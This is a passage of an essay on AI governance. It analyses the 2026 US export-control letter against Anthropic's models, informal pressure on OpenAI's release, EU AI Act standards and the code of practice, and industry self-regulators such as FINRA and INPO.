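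Anthropic stands to benefit from that finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Outsiders would need to see that evaluation to compare it with Anthropic's tests.

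According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June with a second letter that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

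In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Unlike the pledges in the September accord, these promises are backed by a severe sanction, but nobody outside the negotiations knows their exact terms.

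### A private letter about exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The department usually does this by publishing a rule or adding an item to a list. It can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular exports.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule. Nvidia received them as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Keeping these letters private makes sense, because a public warning would give a suspicious buyer time to find another supplier. The June letter, however,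 named no suspicious buyer, and Anthropic needed the same licence whether the customer was an accountant in Lisbon or a Russian spy agency.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about such services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented.

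The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. When a customer in Lisbon sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

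Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from the department, that access to a model may eventually give away much of what its weights contain. A foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But the department's rules already reach the opposite result in a similar case. Although engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

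In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's authority plausible in some respects. He suggests that an individual answer from an AI model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. That would cover working attack code but not help with a spreadsheet, so the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only by finding that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two.

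The legal case for using export law is strongest for the model weights, and therefore for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them. But Rozenshtein points out that barring those employees could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted the employees for Mythos 5 but kept the restriction on ordinary foreign users of Fable 5, for whom the legal case was weaker.

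### Why no court ruled on it

Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). The department therefore doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments, and a judge can't strike down its decision for arbitrary reasoning, the ground on which the Supreme Court struck down the repeal of the airbag rule. *Loper Bright* also gives a challenger little help, because the Court based that decision on one of the exempted provisions.

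Courts can still stop an official who plainly exceeds the powers Congress granted, but they rarely do. The leading example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022), an appeals court opinion about a textile company in Xinjiang, China. The Commerce Department had restricted exports to the company because it believed the company used forced labour. The company argued that the Act didn't allow such restrictions on human-rights grounds.

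The company lost. Katsas wrote that a challenger must show that the department violated a specific, "clear and mandatory" command in the statute. An ordinary misreading of the law isn't enough, and judges give the government extra deference on national security. He quoted an earlier court that called such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The delivery company FedEx had lost a challenge under the same standard that month, according to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

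The argument that remote access is not an export may be right and still fail this test, because a judge could treat the department's view as an ordinary misreading. The House's remote-access bill wouldn't help much, because when the textile company pointed to a pending bill, the court replied that Congress might simply want to settle a disputed point.

A procedural argument looks more promising. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believed the Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. If a court agreed with the four members that the Act requires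 this process, the department would have ignored a specific statutory command.

The exemption doesn't block constitutional claims, as Dong explains in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), an article about export licences for Nvidia's chips.

One customer that sued was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It relied on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. *Legion LegalTech v. United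 States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether using a model remotely is an export.

Anthropic took no part in the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It had good reason to be polite, since Lutnick could restore its best product much faster than a judge could. Courts sometimes decide disputes that end too quickly for an ordinary lawsuit and are likely to recur, but someone has to keep the case going. Although the company that receives such a letter has the strongest case, it often has the least to gain from pursuing it.

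### Requests without an order

In April, White House officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to expand access to an earlier Mythos model from about 50 organisations to 120, but they issued no formal order. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* gives the same two reasons, citing the Wall Street Journal.

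Fear of misuse is a reason for a regulator to limit access to Mythos, and the unauthorised access on the day it was announced gave that fear some support. The worry about computing power is one that any customer might have. A hospital group might also prefer that Anthropic serve fewer of its competitors, but it has no power to regulate Anthropic. An agency that limited access by a published rule would have to defend putting its own use ahead of other people's security. In April, officials could express both concerns privately and leave Anthropic to guess which mattered more. The number of organisations with access still passed 120 in June.

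On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to what it called "a small group of trusted partners". It had first shown officials its plans and the models' abilities. According to Quartz (2026), the request came from two White House offices, about 20 partners would get access, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not one this strict. It wrote that it didn't want this sort of process to become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

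By 8 July the limits had ended. A White House official told Axios that no permission had been necessary and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of officials approving each customer, unless OpenAI had agreed to that voluntarily.

OpenAI presented its choice as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, Fortune (2026) notes. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). But OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models offline. The "real question facing industry", according to HSF Kramer, is whether such reviews are truly voluntary.

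In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to companies that don't follow the route in the June executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. After hearing this, a cautious developer would treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

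### When pressure is unlawful coercion

American courts have long recognised that officials can censor people without a formal ban. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable for young people. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Court held the scheme unconstitutional, although the distributor had in theory been free to ignore the notices.

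The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered an insurer leniency for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten other parties to suppress the group's speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider the official's power over the recipient, the wording and tone of the message, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

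A claim about the OpenAI request would be strong on the first of these points, because the government had just demonstrated its power, but weaker on the rest. Nobody has reported that an official threatened OpenAI, and the company called its decision voluntary, though a developer that needs officials' goodwill might say so whether or not it was true. Kessler's remark was closer to a threat, but he made it after the limits had ended. Even less is known about the wording of the April objection.

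Even a clear threat would not be enough, because both cases rest on the First Amendment, which protects speech. An official who asks a company to delay a model because it can break into computers is objecting to what the model can do, not to an opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. But people who use a hosted model never see its code, and courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are its developer's speech. If they are, the government may still have more freedom to restrict them for what they enable people to do than for the ideas they express.

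The First Amendment would apply more directly if officials were punishing Anthropic for its views. In August, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had done this when it blacklisted the company. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its justification "slim". The judge wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

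Some evidence suggests that the June letter was also retaliation. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But a different department issued the letter after a specific technical report, officials asked OpenAI for limits two weeks later, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. A retaliation claim would therefore be harder to prove than the one against the Pentagon.

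Customers who lost access because of an informal request would also have trouble proving it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users couldn't show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them further harm. A company that Anthropic left out in April would have the same trouble, since Anthropic was already choosing its partners. The law on coercion therefore does little to control this sort of pressure, unless officials use it to suppress speech.

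### Whether Lutnick had the right

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet this standard. Amodei had already asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his essay on AI policy, published days before the letter, though critics might find it odd that the company asked for a blocking power and then objected the first time the government used one.

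The letter bound Anthropic more effectively than any safety framework or accord has. The company publicly disagreed with it but complied within hours, so the rule clearly did not depend on the company's consent. Whether Lutnick had the right to impose it is a separate question, and his results on the five tests of legitimacy are mixed and mostly poor.

He had some authorisation, because Congress gave his department power over exports and he serves an elected president. His claim was stronger than that of the invented official who telephoned the firm running Larch's servers. But Congress may not have meant "exports" to include answering questions over the internet. And if the requests to Anthropic in April and OpenAI in June were really commands, no one has identified a law that authorised them.

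Lutnick did worst at giving public reasons. The public could read his letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. He named neither a dangerous ability nor a threshold, so other developers couldn't tell from the letter what to change to avoid the same treatment. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply equally to everyone. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who have no sympathy for Anthropic's approach to regulation, compared the practice to hanging "a Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory. They predicted that companies would delay useful models as a result.

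Competence is hard to judge from one case. Officials may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked, and the episode did produce a better filter. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order shut down one product to prevent something people could still do with several others. Adam Gleave of the research firm FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". The order also cut off access for the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models.

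Anthropic's main way to challenge the decision was to apply for a licence from the department that had made it. Its customers didn't have that option, and the courts would have intervened only in an extreme case.

The government clearly does better than a company on removability. Voters can replace the president, and Congress can amend the Act or question the officials responsible, as it did in July. But voters can't judge a decision if they don't know the reasons for it, and the foreigners who lost access can't vote. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and concluded that Europe needed its own AI.

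### Acting first and explaining later

The best defence of the letter is that officials faced an emergency. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse the models, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' abilities to nuclear weapons. If attackers could exploit a weakness that night, months of public comment would have made no sense, and publishing the details would have shown them how to do it. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to act, persuasion had already failed, and Congress had given officials no better tool.

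The need to act quickly can justify a decision on poor evidence, at least for a while. Suppose officials hear of a weakness in Larch's model and think there is a 10% chance that it is serious, in which case attackers would do $1 billion of damage a day. The expected cost of leaving the model online is $100 million a day, while taking it offline costs its users $30 million a day, so the officials should take it offline. After three days of testing, they find that older models can do the same things, and the chance of serious damage falls to 2%. The expected cost of having the model online is now $20 million a day, so they should restore it.

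The emergency argument weakens as evidence comes in, so someone has to check whether it still holds. The officials who gave the order are poorly suited to check this alone, because lifting the order early may look like admitting a mistake.

In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, proposed a solution to this problem. Its *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* dealt with an earlier export statute that had much the same exemption from ordinary review. ACUS accepted that the department might have to suspend a licence without warning, but said the exporter should then get a prompt formal hearing if the reason concerned a particular exporter or product. If the evidence was classified, the department could show as much of it as possible to the company's lawyers under a court-style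 secrecy order. ACUS also recommended repealing the exemption, but Congress included one in the 2018 Act.

Anthropic's proposed framework has a similar safeguard, under which an emergency measure would lapse unless a court upheld it. Either approach would have let Lutnick send his letter on the evening of 12 June, but he would then have had to defend it before someone else, probably within days. A delay of that length does limited damage with a hosted model, because the company can switch it back on. The case for acting first would be stronger still if a developer were about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

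A government can make a rule public while keeping a weakness secret. Lutnick could have announced which abilities worried him, what evidence would lead him to lift the controls and whether the same standard applied to other developers without describing the bypass. The four House members asked for this information and offered to hear the sensitive parts in a classified meeting.

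## Standards bodies and codes of practice under European law

Lutnick's letter set no standard that other developers could read and follow. The European Union often has people outside government write the technical detail of such standards. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it relies on two private standards organisations. For general-purpose models, which include frontier models, a group of independent experts wrote a code of practice. A company may decline to follow a standard or the code, but it must still obey the underlying law.

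### How a private standard gains legal force

Since 1985 the EU has limited much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure for these standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The first standard to complete the procedure for the AI Act concerns quality management.

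1. The Act states a requirement. Article 17 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product.
2. The Commission requests a standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, for standards on high-risk systems.
3. CEN and CENELEC write the standard. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it, the public can comment, and the national bodies normally vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July 2026.
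4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It did this for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records.

The reference in the Official Journal creates a "presumption of conformity". If a company follows EN 18286, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. A company can ignore the standard and prove another way that its procedures satisfy Article 17, but that costs more and may not succeed. Most companies therefore have good reason to follow the standard, even though no legislator voted on it.

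### Who writes the AI standards

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the technology industry dominates the writing of AI standards. The report identified 143 members of JTC 21. According to Euronews (2025), 55% of them represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). Microsoft and IBM had four members each. Civil society groups made up 9% of the members.

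The Commission, however, cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may differ partly because they label experts differently, since a freelance consultant could be a consultant in one and an independent expert in the other. Outsiders can't easily check this because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert.

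A head count is also a poor measure of influence. EU law gives a special role to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. They can send experts to any working group, comment on drafts, and submit formal opinions that the national bodies see when they vote, according to a presentation by CEN-CENELEC (2026). They can't vote, though one of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The trade unions' organisation receives only about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards. Most of the experts the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted thought that the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices kept civil society from participating meaningfully.

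The Commission replies that the work needs people who build AI systems. It refuses to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good reason to let Microsoft's engineers take part, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which participants work for Microsoft.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who ruled on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that the substance of standards is meaningfully reviewed before the Commission approves them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

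### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one that August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, counts EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard for the Act so far. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. The draft on AI risk management did not go out for comment until May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. However, the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which give no presumption of conformity.

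In June 2026 the European Parliament and the member states postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The amending law cites the late standards as one reason (European Union, 2026). A private committee with no power to change the Act helped to delay part of it by sixteen months. There is no public evidence that anyone on the committee deliberately slowed the work, but a company that disliked the Act had little reason to finish the standards quickly.

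To develop standards faster, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. Any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 seems not to have skipped the vote, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed on 11 June. If a later standard does skip it, that standard could gain legal force with a serious error that a hospital had already found in the draft.

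### What the courts have decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union set limits on delegating powers to private bodies in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. An Italian steel company challenged a demand for payment, and the Court annulled it. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers that it supervised, but not a wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility to a body the treaty had not entrusted with it. The private bodies also had to meet the duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions.

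Defenders of harmonised standards say the system respects the limits *Meroni* places on delegating power, because the Commission makes the final decision and companies may ignore the standards. Critics answer that companies can rarely ignore the standards in practice, and that the drafters make the important choices. The Court has not struck down the standards system on this ground. The critics' case grows stronger the more a standard settles questions of policy.

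In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a contractor sued its supplier after the mineral pyrite made crushed rock swell and crack a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such rock, although a private body had written it. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. It relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's control over its development.

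The ruling makes it harder to treat a standard as purely private, and it gives judges authority to interpret the text. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity didn't bind an Irish judge deciding whether the rock was good enough under the contract. By the same reasoning, a hospital suing the supplier of a faulty AI system would not lose automatically because the supplier had followed a standard.

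In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free copies of four standards on the safety of toys and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), whose members sell standards. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal because the standards were part of EU law and people must be able to read the law that governs them.

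This leaves a gap while a committee is still drafting. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not decided whether the public may see such documents. The German standards body DIN offered a draft edition of EN 18286 from €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At that price, following 35 standards in development would be a noticeable expense for a patients' group, though a trivial one for Google.

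### Engineers and value judgements

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the best-known criticism of this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), three years before the Act became law. They argued that the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, where engineers with no experience of fundamental rights questions would have to make value judgements about them. They also noted that the European Parliament could not veto the standards.

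For example, the Act requires companies to look for bias in their data and reduce it, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards, as *Standardised bias?* explains. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Engineers can say how to measure the difference and how many applicants a reliable test needs. But whether four percentage points is acceptable is a question about fairness, which engineers have no special claim to answer. If the people writing the standard include a pass mark, they are deciding that question too.

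The usual defence is that legislators should state the goal and leave test methods, such as sample sizes, to specialists. In Europe, the Commission can then reject a standard that does not meet the goal.

The Commission has used this power. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, couldn't satisfy Article 17 because the standard and the Act use "risk" in fundamentally different senses. Its officials also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including technical requirements at the wrong level of detail.

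But the Commission has less power when it can only reject a standard than when it can write one. It says it may not interfere with the technical content of a draft that meets the legal requirements. If it rejects a standard, companies may have nothing to follow when the law takes effect, which puts pressure on the Commission to accept a mediocre text. The Act lets it write "common specifications" in such a case, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission then decides whether the objection is right.

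The committee has sometimes avoided making a value judgement. The Act lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect bias if this is "strictly necessary". James Davenport, who leads one of JTC 21's working groups, explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that his group did not standardise this provision, partly because it lacked the knowledge to define that phrase. The group was right to recognise its limits, but its decision leaves companies without an answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute had found more generally that neither the Act nor its technical standards were likely to resolve the hardest legal and political questions, which will then fall to individual companies until a regulator or judge decides them.

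Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are therefore right about pass marks and similar choices, while the defence holds for methods of measurement. A committee could separate the two by specifying how to measure a difference in error rates and letting a body that answers to voters decide how large a difference is acceptable.

### The code for general-purpose models

The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. Negotiators added these models to the Act late, and formal standard-setting was too slow for the Act's timetable, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to explain how developers could meet their duties in the meantime.

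Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025. More than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment or attend meetings.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and contains something close to a release rule. A developer must decide in advance how much severe risk it would accept, and may put a model on the market only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before launch, it must send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office and must normally have independent outside evaluators assess the model. But the developer sets its own criteria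 for acceptable risk, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on the market.

In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl found that developers had been invited to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments. Critics also pointed to changes in the text. The second draft required every developer of an advanced model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third made this assessment optional.

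The study provides good evidence of unequal access. It can't establish that access caused the changes, because the experts may have had their own reasons for them, such as wanting to focus on dangers specific to the most advanced models. Companies also didn't get everything they wanted. Joel Kaplan of Meta complained that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry significantly shaped the code and that the code gives developers considerable discretion over how to comply.

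The European Commission and a board of national representatives confirmed in August 2025 that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists who has signed it.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
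| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others |

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories, slightly more than are on the list now.

The Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But they don't get the presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards, so the Commission can still decide that a developer that followed the code has broken the law.

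A company that declines to sign the code of practice must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta must do this for all its duties under the Act, and xAI must do it for its duties on transparency and copyright.

### An optional code with compulsory duties

Critics argue that rules needing a company's consent are not governance. The code is a useful test of that argument because it looks voluntary but is backed by a statute.

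Suppose that Larch, the invented company, sells in Europe and signs the code. Three weeks before Larch's planned release, a rival launches a similar model, and Larch withdraws from the code to skip the outside evaluation. If Larch had made its promise only on its website, withdrawing it would have ended the commitment. Under European law, Larch would still have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could still fine Larch or order it to withdraw the model. Larch's consent affects how it shows compliance, but the duties apply without it.

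The critics' argument therefore does not apply to the Act's duties, but it has some force against details that appear only in the code. A company can gain more by leaving the code when the statute is vague. For example, the Act requires Larch to test its model but doesn't expressly require outside testers, so Larch could argue that its own engineers' tests are enough. The Commission might disagree, and a court might eventually have to decide, but by then the model would probably have been on sale for months.

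The Commission has reduced this advantage. In its guidelines of July 2025, it suggests that a company outside the code could compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences, and it warns that such a company may receive more requests for information. Officials may therefore judge even Meta, which refused to sign, by the code. This makes the duties harder to evade, but Meta can fairly complain that thirteen unelected experts wrote the code and no parliament voted on it. The best answer is that Parliament authorised a code in the Act, and that Meta may still persuade the Commission or the EU's courts that a different method meets the same duty.

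The Commission could go further and approve the code in a legal act that gives it "general validity" throughout the EU. According to Digital Policy Alert, a complaint that led to an Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026 suggested this step. The Act doesn't specify what general validity would mean for a company that hasn't signed. If general validity made every detail compulsory, the code would need more of the safeguards of legislation, including a vote by people the public can remove from office.

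A company can avoid both the code and the Act by staying out of the European market. It would give up only its European customers, whereas Locke's resident had to give up his land to escape the law. That would be a large loss for a large company, but a small laboratory that publishes its weights abroad may have few European customers.

There is little evidence so far on whether signing the code changes what companies do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compared how much signatories and other developers disclosed, and concluded that the policy had minimal effect at that point because the code had appeared midway through the study and the Act's penalties were not yet enforceable. Mistral, the only EU company in the index, scored lowest among the companies that had signed the full code.

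The Commission can now impose those penalties. It reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed every chapter of the code. If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will have to decide whether the companies followed the code and, if so, how far that protects them.

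## Industry-run regulators and private auditors

The committees that write Europe's AI standards don't inspect or punish companies. Google and others have proposed an industry-funded American body that would both write rules for frontier models and enforce them. They usually base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees stockbrokers in the United States.

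### How FINRA works

FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its staff draft the rules, usually after consulting brokers, and its board approves them. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) counts 10 industry governors on the board and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

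A new rule then goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. The SEC invites public comment and normally has to approve the rule before it takes effect. It can also delete or rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its hearing panels can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

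Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that resigned would have to close, so FINRA's rules are binding even though a private body writes them.

The SEC has tightened its control over brokers' self-regulation since the 1930s. Its chairman at the time, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to let brokers police themselves while it kept a loaded shotgun behind the door. The Cato Institute (2026) writes that the agency has since "moved from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Cato accepts that some of this added control was justified, because a body that can fine firms and shut them out of a market does much more than give advice.

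FINRA has also missed serious frauds. In 2009, a review it commissioned found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before the scheme collapsed. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. Stanford's case supports this only in part, because the SEC, a public agency, had suspected him since 1997 and did no better.

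### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has far less legal power than FINRA. American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, visit each nuclear plant and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO can't fine a company or close a reactor, yet every American nuclear operator joined, and most took its criticism seriously.

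*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, explains why. The operators believed that another accident at any plant could end nuclear power at all of them. INPO's president announced the grades at an annual meeting of chief executives, which embarrassed badly run companies in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer required membership and charged less for plants with good grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, backed this system with its power to shut a plant.

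The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mattered most for the worst performer, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure worked only after the Commission had cut off the plant's revenue. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

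AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear, because a disaster with one company's model would probably bring harsh laws for all of them. But electricity companies in the 1980s mostly served separate territories, so they could help a neighbour run its reactor safely without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell to the same businesses. Developers also have no common insurer that would charge them more for a bad grade, and no federal agency licenses their models.

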